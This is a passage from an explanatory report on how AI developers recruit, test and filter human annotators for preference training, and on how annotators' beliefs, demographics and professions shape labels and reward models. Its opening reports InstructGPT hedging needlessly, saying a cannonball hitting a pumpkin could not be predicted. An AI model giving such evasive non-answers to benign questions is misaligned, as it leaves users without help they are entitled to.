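The researchers suspected that InstructGPT hedged partly because they had told annotators to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, for example, the model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. OpenAI at least said that it had chosen people for their agreement with its staff, whether or not a developer is entitled to do so.

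### Gold items

Companies keep testing annotators after they pass the admission test. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) outlines the usual method. Researchers label a small set of examples very carefully, mix them into everyone's tasks, and compare each annotator's answers with the researchers' answers. This gives annotators a reason to move towards those answers, and newcomers a reason to copy experienced colleagues.

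Gold items affect how people answer as well as who stays. A doctor who thinks the official answer is too cautious can keep the job by learning to give that answer. Coyne treats testing against the designers' own labels as a clear sign that annotators are there to extend the designers' judgments.

The result also depends on which questions the company picks. Suppose it hides 100 gold items in the work of two paediatricians. Sixty concern safe doses and have a right answer. The other forty concern how readily to send a family to a clinic, and their official answers reflect the company's level of caution. The first doctor gets every dose right but agrees with the company on only half of the clinic questions, and scores 80%. The second gets 15 of the doses wrong but agrees with the company on every clinic question, and scores 85%. If the cutoff is 82%, the company keeps only the second doctor,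 who gets doses dangerously wrong. It could avoid this by scoring the two kinds of question separately.

### Comparison with other annotators

A company can also give the same task to several people and see how often they agree, which needs no official answer. Some agreement happens by luck, so researchers often use a corrected measure such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

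If two annotators each pick either of two answers half the time, they will agree by chance on 50% of items. Agreement of 75% then gives a kappa of 0.5, and 63% gives 0.26. Correcting for chance matters more when one answer is much more common than the other. Two annotators who each mark nine answers in ten as harmless, at random, will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so observed agreement of 85% would give a kappa of only 0.17.

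Filtering evaluators by this comparison favours those who judge as most of their colleagues do, or who can guess what their colleagues will say. An evaluator who disagrees with the rest scores badly even if she is the only one who noticed a mistake. But a company can measure disagreement without punishing it. POLLUX assigned two experts to each specialised criterion, three to each general or subjective one, and five to each check for a critical fault. In 15,300 cases with only two experts, about a tenth of the final total, the two disagreed. The team kept these cases and averaged the scores, after checking that leaving them out did not change the ranking of the models.

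### How Anthropic chose its annotators in 2022

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not filter people on agreement for its early assistant. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would be better judges of its answers. Reading someone's conversations was also simpler than checking their choices. The team hoped that varied data from many people would be as useful as a smaller set it had checked more heavily.

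The team began with American workers on Mechanical Turk who held the marketplace's "Masters" qualification. In an informal trial, workers from the wider international pool had produced poorer data, based on the team's spot checks. The researchers then identified the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and reviewed their conversations for sophistication and variety. Those who did well joined a "select" group. With contractors from Upwork, whom the team vetted in a similarly light way, this group came to about 30 people. The team also banned a small number of workers for very poor data.

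The team therefore filtered people first by how much work they did, then by their writing. It was unlikely to notice someone who did an hour a week, however thoughtfully. In a survey of the workers, the select group was younger than the general group. Of 28 select workers, 13 were under 35 and none was 55 or older. Of 115 general workers, 29 were under 35 and 18 were 55 or older. About half of the select group came from Upwork, so the age gap may reflect who uses that site rather than whose conversations the researchers liked.

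Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant, but its instructions included examples of great and terrible replies and a rule never to reward a false statement. Staff also discussed difficult cases with the select group on Slack. Workers didn't have to match the researchers' answers to stay, but this guidance could still bring the researchers' preferences into the data.

When the team later measured agreement on about 320 comparisons, its researchers and workers chose the same answer only about 63% of the time. The team called this rate poor by the standards of similar projects but suspected that the sample was unusually difficult. The largest reward model, trained on the workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, which suggests that some of the disagreement was random and that training averaged it out. Other faults were consistent.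 Workers often preferred answers that contained broken web links, which they could have discovered by clicking.

Bai and colleagues tried having workers review each other's conversations and choices. As conversations became more sophisticated, it became harder to say which reply was better, so workers who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores. A strict cutoff on agreement scores would have removed some of them and kept workers who asked easy questions. The team also considered judging workers' conversation skill by their skill as reviewers, but the results matched its own spot checks poorly.

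The idea that good writers make good judges is still a guess. *Cicero* looked at a related idea, that the best workers write more complex justifications. After its researchers improved the training, they found no significant correlation between the complexity of workers' justifications and their initial accuracy at identifying relationships described in a text. That task is much narrower than judging a conversation, so the result doesn't refute Anthropic's approach, but it is a reason not to take fluent writing as proof of good judgment.

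### Reviewers' scores

Reviewers can assess work that has no single right answer, such as a prompt or a rubric. For POLLUX, two of the researchers checked each new task against written definitions of its type and difficulty, and sent 16% of the tasks back for revision. A separate panel of editors corrected spelling errors and misprints.

Reviews of this kind favour people who produce what the specification describes. That keeps a collection consistent, but a lawyer whose question is difficult in a way the specification doesn't cover may have to make it more conventional. Format rules for explanations have a similar effect. Martynov and colleagues required a written reason for every score and deleted scores whose reasons did not follow the required format. An expert with sound judgment who often missed the format would lose more labels than a colleague who followed it.

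Some checks at Outlier are automatic. A teacher with a PhD told AlgorithmWatch they had spent two hours reworking a document after the system flagged two problems. The teacher fixed one but could not work out what was wrong with the other. Time was running out, and the teacher might not be paid for the task. A contractor in this position learns to write whatever passes the check, whether or not it improves the document.

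### Time limits

Outlier uses a Hubstaff timer, which contractors can pause for breaks. Contractors who exceed the time limit can abandon the task without pay or continue at a lower rate. Two workers on different continents told AlgorithmWatch that on some projects they were paid nothing if they still hadn't finished after the permitted overtime. A language specialist in Western Europe said that tasks meant to take an hour were generally too hard to finish in that time.

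Time limits like these favour speed and familiarity with the format. An expert who stops to look up a clinical guideline or changes her mind halfway through earns less than one who trusts a first impression. For comparison, POLLUX's experts spent an average of about 50 minutes grading each answer. A fast worker may be careless, or may be a specialist who sees at once what a novice needs ten minutes to find. To tell which, a company would have to let some people work without a time limit and compare the results.

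Paying by the task has a similar effect even without a timer. Anthropic's select group contained similar numbers of workers from Mechanical Turk, where the company paid by the task, and Upwork, where it could easily pay by the hour. The Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week, or roughly four to six times as many per person. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to the pay structure, which encouraged quicker conversations, and partly to these workers' choice to take on more tasks. Both groups had passed the same light vetting, but the reward model was trained on far more comparisons from the Mechanical Turk workers.

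### Removal from a project

Suppliers can remove people without much explanation. A worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that they had spent about three days comparing pairs of AI answers for Outlier and earned about $20 to $30. The worker said Outlier then emailed about a policy breach, suspended the account and paid nothing. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch's enquiries but did not answer its specific questions. Without both sides of such a case, an outsider can't tell whether the company removed a cheat, a careless worker or someone whose honest answers looked odd.

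Other removals have little to do with anyone's work. In October 2024, a lawsuit accused Scale AI, Outlier and the recruitment company HireArt of dismissing more than 500 workers without the legally required 60 days' notice. Dropping everyone at once doesn't directly favour any kind of judgment. Selection happens later, when some people wait for the next project and others find steadier work.

### What developers and researchers disclose

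For his 2025 survey, Chalkidis searched the public documents on GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen for answers to ten questions, including how developers hire, select and prepare annotators and whether they filter the preferences they collect. The documents mostly explained the format of the annotation work but gave little detail on selection, training or filtering. Chalkidis was especially concerned that recent documents do not disclose how developers collect human feedback. For GPT-3.5 and the first Claude, the survey relies on 2022 research by OpenAI and Anthropic, so some of the most specific public information about hiring concerns models now several generations old.

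Academic researchers disclose more, but unevenly. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025 on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. The papers described 2,667 annotation tasks, and an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted the details. On a smaller set that people had also checked, the model matched the agreed answers just under 80% of the time, about as often as two human readers matched each other.

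| Detail | Share of tasks for which the paper reports it |
|---|---|
| How researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items annotated | 86.0% |
| Access to the annotation guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

A typical paper therefore states that its annotators were, for example, doctors or crowdworkers, but not how the researchers trained them beforehand. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also say that papers substantially underreport demographics and agreement scores. Papers that used people to evaluate models gave less information than papers that used them to build datasets. The true reporting rates may be even lower, because the search favoured papers that mentioned annotation in their titles or abstracts.

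When details are missing, readers can't work out whose judgments a dataset contains. The gaps don't prove that researchers skipped a step, since they may have trained their annotators well and forgotten to mention it. The team checked 72 tasks from 41 papers by hand. About a quarter of those papers dealt with subjective or social uses of language, such as hate speech and political stance, yet none of the 72 descriptions gave the annotators' political orientation.

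## Do evaluators' identities and beliefs change their labels?

The lack of information about annotators' politics matters only if politics, or other beliefs and traits, change the labels people give. In much of the research, general annotators, usually Americans working online, rate social media posts for offensiveness. A doctor who grades medical answers does a different job, so the findings apply only partly to experts.

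### Racist posts and political beliefs

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies of how Americans' beliefs relate to their ratings of toxic language. In one, 641 Mechanical Turk workers rated how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were. The researchers recruited for variety, though 85% of participants were white and 59% were liberal. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were ordinary messages in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swearing but no insult to any group. Participants then answered questions about their politics and seven attitudes, including their views on race, tradition and free speech.

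The table gives correlations between these answers and each person's average rating. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a negative correlation means that people who scored higher on the belief tended to give lower ratings.

| Posts and rating | Conservative politics | Racist beliefs | Traditional values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black posts, rated for racism | −0.44 | −0.57 | −0.24 |
| African American English, rated for racism | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.09 | Not significant |
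| Swearing, rated for offensiveness | 0.17 | Not significant | 0.25 |

People who thought offensive speech should be free from censorship also rated the anti-Black posts as less racist (−0.47), while people who thought hate speech harms its targets rated them as more racist (0.53). Participants' race mattered much less. Black participants found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 vs. 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found them. The researchers also expected white participants to find African American English more offensive, but found no significant difference.

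The largest correlation partly reflects an overlap between the questionnaire and the posts. The racist-beliefs scale measures, among other things, denial that racial inequality exists. One post claims that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal, and another reads "I don't get government benefits just for being white". People who agree with such statements are unlikely to call them racist, so the scale and the labels to some extent measure the same opinion. The finding still matters to a company that collects labels, because annotators' opinions end up in the data despite this overlap.

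In the other study, which was closer to ordinary annotation work, 173 people rated 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post. Annotators with stronger racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist (model coefficient −0.19). Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more racist (0.21) and more offensive (0.14).

The conservatives in these studies were more tolerant of racist remarks and less tolerant of swearing. If a company's annotators lean left, its model may learn the opposite pattern while its average toxicity score barely changes. The company would miss the change if it monitored only the average.

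### Sexist tweets

*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) found that right-leaning annotators were more likely to label tweets as hate speech. The team drew 140 tweets from those mentioning seven public figures, and 109 American workers on Mechanical Turk labelled 30 each. Each worker judged whether 15 of the tweets were hate speech and sorted the other 15 into five kinds of hate speech or none. Three of the researchers, one of them an expert on anti-discrimination law, had already labelled all 140 tweets and marked 50 (36%) as hate speech. The study defines "accuracy" as agreement with these labels.

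In the yes-or-no task, left-leaning workers agreed with the researchers on 70% of tweets, right-leaning workers on 63% and centrists on 58%. Left-leaning workers marked 29% of tweets as hate speech and right-leaning workers 42%. When workers had to choose a category, the shares marked as hate speech rose to 45% and 68%.

Personality was related to the labels too. Workers who scored higher on agreeableness, the tendency to be warm and cooperative, agreed with the researchers more often (a correlation of 0.46). Those who scored higher on benevolent sexism, a protective but condescending attitude towards women, agreed less often (−0.47), while the correlation for open hostility towards women was weaker (−0.17). Workers who scored higher on a scale of moral integrity also agreed less often (−0.61), which is hard to explain.

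The result for agreeableness does not show that following the criteria improves labels, because agreeable evaluators may not follow the criteria more closely than others do.

Careless answering could also produce part of this pattern. Someone who clicks at random will mark about half the tweets as hate speech, more than the researchers did, and will agree with them about half the time. Their questionnaire scores will also be closer to the middle of each scale, which typically means a lower score for agreeableness and a higher one for sexism. The team excluded nine workers who failed attention checks. But workers spent an average of only 14 seconds on each tweet in the yes-or-no task, and the centrists' 58% is not far above the 50% expected from random answers. If right-leaning and centrist workers in this sample were more careless, some of the apparent effect of politics is due to carelessness.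 Whatever the cause, a company that used the researchers' labels as gold items would have kept a larger share of the left-leaning workers than of the others.

### Age, race and country

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, collected 45,000 annotations from nearly 1,500 people on four language tasks and concluded that annotators' backgrounds influence their decisions in all four. For the offensiveness task, 262 people rated Reddit comments on a five-point scale. People aged 25 to 29 gave ratings about 0.30 points lower than the reference age group, and Black annotators gave ratings 0.18 points higher than the reference racial group. The difference between women and men was 0.02 points and not significant.

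These figures come from *Who and What?*, in which Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reproduced the original analysis and found a problem with it. The original analysis accounted for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some people being harsher raters than others. Each person rated about 50 comments. If one harsh rater is 62, the data contains about 50 harsh ratings from someone in their early sixties, and the original method treats them almost as if they came from 50 different people.

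When Maurer and colleagues gave each annotator a personal baseline, none of the demographic effects remained statistically significant. The estimates hardly changed, but they became less precise. The difference for Black annotators went from 0.183 to 0.187 points, while its margin of error became about three and a half times as wide. The data was now compatible with anything from 0.13 points lower to 0.50 points higher. The sample of 262 people is therefore too small to settle whether race or age makes a difference.

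Maurer and colleagues then looked for effects across four collections of harmful language, this time including hundreds of text features. Their method pushes weak or uncertain effects towards zero, so it probably misses some real ones. In the Reddit data and a collection of hate speech, no annotator trait had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations did. Older annotators reacted more strongly than younger ones to hateful words in the Reddit comments. In the hate speech data, ratings fell with age among strong conservatives and rose with age among strong liberals.

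For another collection, the team randomly split the annotators into two halves and analysed each separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both, although the halves had similar backgrounds and the same instructions and texts. The right way to correct a pool for the effect of, say, age will therefore probably change from one project to the next.

The annotators in that experiment came from a cross-cultural study, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped the countries into eight regions, and asked each person to rate the offensiveness of 40 social media comments from 0 to 4. Average ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and in a group of East and Southeast Asian countries to 1.19 in Arab countries. Ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. The differences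 remained after the researchers allowed for age, gender or social status, and a written definition of offensiveness narrowed them but did not remove them. Participants had to read and write English well, so they may not be typical of their countries.

Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. People's moral values explained some of the individual differences. A person who scored one point above their country's average on care, which is concern about harm to others, rated comments 0.14 points higher. The country's average care score had no significant effect.

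### Predicting one person's label

Knowing annotators' backgrounds usually helps very little in predicting their labels. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analysed ten sets of ratings on subjects such as toxicity, politeness and irony, and found that annotators' traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. By comparison, the same kind of analysis explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted for president in 2012.

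In Sap and colleagues' larger collection of posts, evaluators' traits explained 4.5% of the variance in ratings, and differences between the posts explained about 57%. Hu and Collier suggest that unmeasured personality traits and complex moral and political beliefs may account for some of the remaining 39%. Ratings that express no settled opinion may also account for some of it. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) consider such ratings common in judgments about values.

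Machine learning experiments have given similar results. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict how each of 5,002 people would label comments for toxicity, based on that person's other labels. They then added the person's gender, age, education or sexual orientation. For women, the model scored 62.23 out of 100 without gender information and 62.25 with it. When the researchers shuffled people into random groups, it scored 62.41. None of the differences was significant. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

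It was hard for demographics to improve predictions in that test, because the model had already learned from each person's own labels. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) also tested predictions for annotators whose labels were not in the training data. It combined five datasets with 2,614 annotators and used their age, gender, race and education. For new annotators, these details improved predictions only negligibly over the text alone. They helped for annotators whose other labels were in the training data, but mainly when someone's combination of traits was unique. The model could then use the combination to identify the individual, and it learned little about the groups that person belonged to.

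Neither experiment used politics or attitudes to race, though these were among the strongest predictors of ratings for racist posts. *Beyond Demographics* also cites conflicting work by Fleisig and colleagues in 2023, in which demographic details improved predictions and annotators' identities did not.

Results for gender also vary. In the study of 15 posts, women rated the anti-Black posts as more racist than men did. On Reddit comments, the difference was close to zero. In the yes-or-no task, women marked more tweets as hate speech than men did (42% against 31%), but the difference was not significant when they had to choose a category. Women and men agreed with the researchers about equally often. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* cites Biester and colleagues, who found no significant gender differences in four tasks.

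The results may be mixed because identity matters most when the text is about that identity. Orlikowski and colleagues cite research in which LGBTQ annotators tended to find homophobic content more toxic than other annotators did. Maurer and colleagues found signs that women gave higher ratings to comments containing slurs related to prostitution. Both effects would be smaller on average across a dataset of miscellaneous comments.

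### Why small effects can still matter

A group difference can be reliable and still say little about any one person. In the study of 641 people, the gap between women's and men's average racism ratings for anti-Black posts was 0.34 standard deviations. A standard deviation is a measure of the usual spread within a group. For two groups of equal size whose averages differ by d standard deviations, group membership explains this share of the variance:

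share explained = d² / (d² + 4)

With d at 0.34, the share is just under 3%. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman will give a higher average rating than a randomly chosen man about 60% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected if the two groups rated alike. But the study had hundreds of people in each group, and the gap was more than four times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

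The same arithmetic helps explain why traits can look strong in one analysis and weak in another. The correlation of −0.57 between racist beliefs and ratings of anti-Black posts means that those beliefs account for about 33% of the variance (the square of the correlation). That figure is for each person's average rating of five posts of the same kind, and averaging removes much of the noise in single ratings. Hu and Collier's 4.5% is for single ratings of a mixture of posts. Their model also gave each trait one effect for all posts. If conservatives rate racist remarks lower and African American English higher, the two effects partly cancel, and politics seems to matter less than it does.

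Explained variance measures how well a trait predicts one person's label, but someone training a reward model also needs to know how much the overall result would change if different people did the labelling. Suppose paediatricians fall into two equal groups, and 55% of one group and 45% of the other prefer the more cautious of two replies to a parent. Group membership then explains only 1% of the variance in their choices. If a company hires only from the more cautious group, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a score gap of 0.20 in favour of the cautious reply. With the illustrative β of 0.1, ideal training would produce a model that gives this reply about 88% of the time. If the company hires only from the other group, the figure is about 12%.

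Few companies would hire from only one side, and real training follows the formula less closely, but a milder imbalance still has an effect. If 70% of the hired paediatricians come from the more cautious group, 52% of all choices favour the cautious reply, and ideal training would make the model give that reply about 69% of the time. So a trait that explains 1% of the variance can change what a model usually does if selection favours one group.

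Individual differences, by contrast, cancel out in a large pool unless selection favours people on one side. In the study of 21 countries, individuals' general harshness varied by roughly 0.8 points on the five-point scale. This variation alone would typically shift the average of a random pool of ten people by about a quarter of a point, and that of a pool of 1,000 by about 0.03. Hiring more people from either the harshest or the most lenient region would not shrink the 0.39-point gap between them. A pool of scarce specialists may therefore lean one way as a group and also be too small for individual differences to cancel out.

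### Judgments of AI answers

People use AI answers as well as judge them, so their preferences between answers might depend on different traits than their judgments of posts do. Yunusov, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Matters*, tested whether people with different personalities find different chatbots helpful. They recruited 32 university students, eight from each of four types in the Keirsey Temperament Sorter, a personality questionnaire. Half of each type worked with GPT-4 and half with Claude 3.5, without knowing which. Each student analysed data, wrote poems, improved an email and solved an archaeological puzzle with the chatbot's help, and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 5 after each task.

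Students who tested as "Rationals" (analytical) on the questionnaire gave GPT-4 an average of 4.3 and Claude 3.7. "Idealists" (imaginative and driven by values) gave GPT-4 3.6 and Claude 4.4. These gaps are very large, at 1.31 and 1.44 standard deviations. Yet across all 32 students, the two models' averages were almost the same, at 3.87 and 3.85. If the pattern is real, two pools of annotators with different personalities could push a model in opposite directions even though the overall average shows almost no preference.

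The sample is far too small to establish that. Each comparison is between two groups of four students, so a rough 95% range for the Rationals' preference runs from −0.2 to 2.8 standard deviations, which includes no preference. The researchers also looked at several types and tasks, which made a striking result more likely to appear by chance. No student tried both models, so one unusually generous rater could shift a group's average considerably. Annotators who compare two answers side by side would at least apply the same standards to both.

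DICES, a larger dataset, covers safety rather than helpfulness. It contains ratings of 350 conversations between people and AI systems, and the version in *Beyond Demographics* has 104 annotators. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) write in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that the main finding from DICES was substantial disagreement that demographic factors systematically predicted. But Orlikowski and colleagues gained almost nothing when they used the same kind of information to predict the ratings of unseen annotators. As with offensive posts, both results can be true, because groups may differ on average while their members vary too much for the average to predict any one member's ratings well.

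The DICES experiment used age, gender, race and education, and the student study used personality types. Neither tested whether enthusiasm for AI or political ideology changes which answer a person prefers. Both traits could plausibly matter, because an enthusiast may forgive a confident mistake that a sceptic would penalise, and a libertarian may object to a warning that another person finds responsible.

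### Doctors judging the same answers

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the grades that 186 physicians gave AI answers for HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test. The physicians judged whether answers met particular criteria, usually with two physicians to a case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variance in grades, while the criterion explained 15.8% and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points.

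Which physician gave a grade therefore mattered far less than which annotator gave a rating in the study of offensiveness, where the annotator's identity explained 39.5% of the variation. Shared training or the written criteria may have made the physicians grade more alike. OpenAI also selected the physicians, and its selection may have excluded doctors with very different standards. We cannot tell these explanations apart from the grades alone. The two percentages are also not strictly comparable, because the physicians gave yes-or-no grades and the annotators used a five-point scale.

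The 2.4% also reflects only differences in how generous physicians are overall. Suppose that half the criteria reward caution and half reward reassurance. One doctor accepts 85% of answers on the cautious criteria and 69% on the reassuring ones, and another does the reverse. Both accept 77% overall, which is close to the average in HealthBench, so they are equally generous by this measure. Their disagreement about caution is part of the 81.8%, along with mistakes, changes of mind and everything else that varies from case to case.

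Borgohain and Mariathas offer some clues about that remainder. Physicians disagreed in 19.2% of cases on hedging, 25.8% of those on emergency referrals and 30% of those on whether the AI should have asked for more information. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Perhaps doctors can agree that nobody knows the answer, but fill gaps in a patient's story with different assumptions. Those assumptions could come from clinical experience, personal beliefs or a hurried reading of the question. The physicians are anonymous in the data, so the researchers had to guess their specialties from the cases they graded and had no information on their politics or religion.

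In the studies of offensive posts, politics was strongly related to ratings when the posts were about race and weakly related when they were not. By analogy, a doctor's religion is more likely to affect how they grade an answer about abortion or assisted dying than one about the right dose of paracetamol, and a lawyer's politics should matter more for gun rights than for filing deadlines. Professional standards might narrow such differences, since a doctor can know what the guidelines recommend and grade accordingly. The general annotators had no comparable standard for deciding whether a remark was racist.

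Professional training can also give people firmer reasons to disagree. Jafari and colleagues asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists received the same instructions and used the same rubric to rate eight factors on a five-point scale. The team measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when raters agree and close to 0 when their ratings have little in common. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers usually want as a minimum. On one factor, a different measure of agreement was −0.20, meaning the psychiatrists agreed less often than chance would predict.

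The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous, and least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Some of the differences between raters were consistent, with gaps of up to 1.69 points. In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their ratings by their different approaches to treatment. One approach put safety first, another focused first on keeping the person engaged, and a third stressed the person's culture. A reply that tells a suicidal user to call a crisis line and then ends the conversation might satisfy the first approach but not the second.

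A sample of three psychiatrists shows that such a split can occur, but it is too small to show how common each approach is in the profession, or whether psychiatrists' approaches are related to their political or religious beliefs. A company that dropped whichever psychiatrist disagreed most with the other two would improve its agreement score, but it might also remove an entire approach to treatment from its data.

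## Do quality filters remove mistakes or dissent?

A quality filter is any rule for removing people or labels that seem unreliable, such as dropping the psychiatrist who disagrees most with the others. Careless people and dissenters both give unusual answers, so a filter based only on answers will usually remove some of each. How much damage this does depends on whether passing the filter is related to the judgment the company wants to measure.

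### When selection changes an average

Suppose every member of a profession compares the same two answers. Let Y be 1 for a person who prefers answer X and 0 for a person who doesn't. Let S be 1 for a person who gets through selection and 0 for everyone else. The error that selection causes is then:

mean of Y among those selected − mean of Y in the profession = Cov(S, Y) / P(S = 1)

P(S = 1) is the share of the profession who pass the filter. Cov(S, Y), the covariance, is the share who both pass and prefer X, minus the share who would do both if the two were unrelated. If passing is unrelated to preferring X, the covariance and the error are both zero. The covariance can differ between questions, because a filter can be unrelated to doctors' views on doses but closely related to their views on when to send a family to a clinic.

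Because the formula divides by the share selected, a weak relationship can cause a large error when few people get through. The same problem occurs in polling. In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Chooi (2026) applied a rearranged version of the formula to a survey of 60,000 Americans around the 2024 presidential election. The organisers had matched respondents to the adult population on traits such as gender and race. Among people who voted, the correlation between taking part and voting for Donald Trump was only −0.003, yet the unweighted survey understated Trump's support across the states. When all respondents were counted, the 4,222 people in the Texas sample were about as informative as 19 Texans chosen at random.

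A data company that recruits ten times as many doctors through the same channels would therefore get a more precise but still biased estimate. Matching the doctors to the profession by age and sex might not help either, since the pollsters had done something similar.

### A worked example

In an invented profession, 60% of members belong to group A and 40% to group B. Members of A choose answer X, perhaps the more cautious reply to a worried parent, 80% of the time. Members of B choose it 30% of the time, so overall support for X is 60%.

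A data company advertises for annotators, and 10% of group A and 5% of group B apply. Applicants make up 8% of the profession. People who apply and prefer X make up 5.4% of the profession, compared with the 4.8% expected if applying were unrelated to preferring X. The difference is the covariance, 0.6%, and dividing it by 8% gives an error of 7.5 percentage points. Support for X is 67.5% among applicants, compared with 60% across the profession.

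The company then tests applicants on ten gold items and keeps those who give the official answer at least seven times. If the items concern caution and the official answer is always the X-like one, about 88% of group A and about 1% of group B pass.

| Who supplies the labels | Group A's share | Support for X | Reward model's score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole profession | 60% | 60% | 0.41 |
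| Everyone who applies | 75% | 67.5% | 0.73 |
| Those who pass ten value-laden gold items | 99.6% | 80% | 1.37 |
| Those who pass ten factual gold items | 75% | 67.5% | 0.73 |

The last row assumes that both groups answer factual questions equally well. If members of each group get 90% right, about 99% of each group pass, and the mix of views stays the same. The factual test still screens out most people who guess, since picking at random between two answers gives only a 17% chance of passing.

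That guesser has the same 17% chance of passing the value-laden test, while an honest member of group B has a 1% chance. A test meant to guarantee quality is therefore about 16 times as likely to keep someone who flips a coin as someone who reads every question and disagrees with the company.

The example assumes that each person's choices vary somewhat. If instead 80% of group A and 30% of group B always chose the X-like answer and the rest never did, the value-laden test would remove everyone who disagreed with it. Support for X among the remaining evaluators would be 100%, and no finite score gap would fit the data.

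Selection can also reverse a majority. If group A were only 30% of the profession, overall support for X would be 45%. At the same application rates, support would be 53% among applicants and 79% among those who passed the value-laden test. The reward model would learn to give higher scores to an answer that most of the profession rejects.

### Ratings that do not repeat

Companies filter labels because some are worthless. Ghafouri and colleagues found examples in PRISM, a dataset in which people chatted with AI models and scored the replies from 1 to 100. Occasionally the same person scored the same reply to the same message more than once. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as a reply to "Hello". Another gave scores of 89 and later 15 to a correct explanation of whether burying a geocache is allowed.

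The team examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points, and by 35 on average. They attributed 25 cases to non-attitudes, a survey research term for answers people give without holding an opinion. In 14 cases, they thought the person had formed a preference on the spot. One annotator scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like misreading, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

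These labels are the researchers' interpretations, based partly on the content, so a greeting was almost certain to count as a non-attitude. The 44 cases also don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers picked them for being inconsistent. Among near-identical exchanges in general, large differences appeared in 20% of pairs in the paper's main analysis and in 55% of a much wider set in an appendix.

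The team's other source was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 people on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants, each rated how harmful the same 150 requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. The requests ran from benign to plainly harmful, and the researchers deliberately included many borderline ones. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of differently worded requests with much the same meaning. In three pairs that they considered equivalent, about 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

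Not all of this is noise. Annotators rated the first reactor request 80 on average and the second 65, so as a group they saw a difference between two requests that the researchers treated as the same. This may be because only one of the requests mentions ignoring alarms.

### The 13-point gap

To score each annotator's consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy. They measured how much a person's ratings varied within a theme and divided this by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 suggests the person rated similar requests similarly, and a ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference.

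The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests an average of 13.19 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. Across individual annotators, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. If unreliable annotators only added random error around the same average, the two halves' average ratings would have been about equal.

A company that kept only the consistent half would raise its average by about 6.6 points. This is half the 13-point gap between the two halves, because the original average lies midway between them. The selection formula gives the same answer, since the covariance of about 3.3 divided by the selected share of 0.5 is about 6.6.

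Filtering also changed which requests were judged harmful. The team simulated votes by five annotators on each request and counted it as harmful if most rated it above 50. The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the verdict on 18.6% of requests. According to its appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts flipped when only consistent annotators voted and 11 when only inconsistent ones did. These total 28, or just under 19%, so the 18.6% figure seems to combine the two. A company would keep only the consistent half, which flipped about 11% of verdicts. Some of those flips would probably happen with any half of the annotators, because many requests were borderline and five votes are few. The paper gives no figure for a randomly chosen half.

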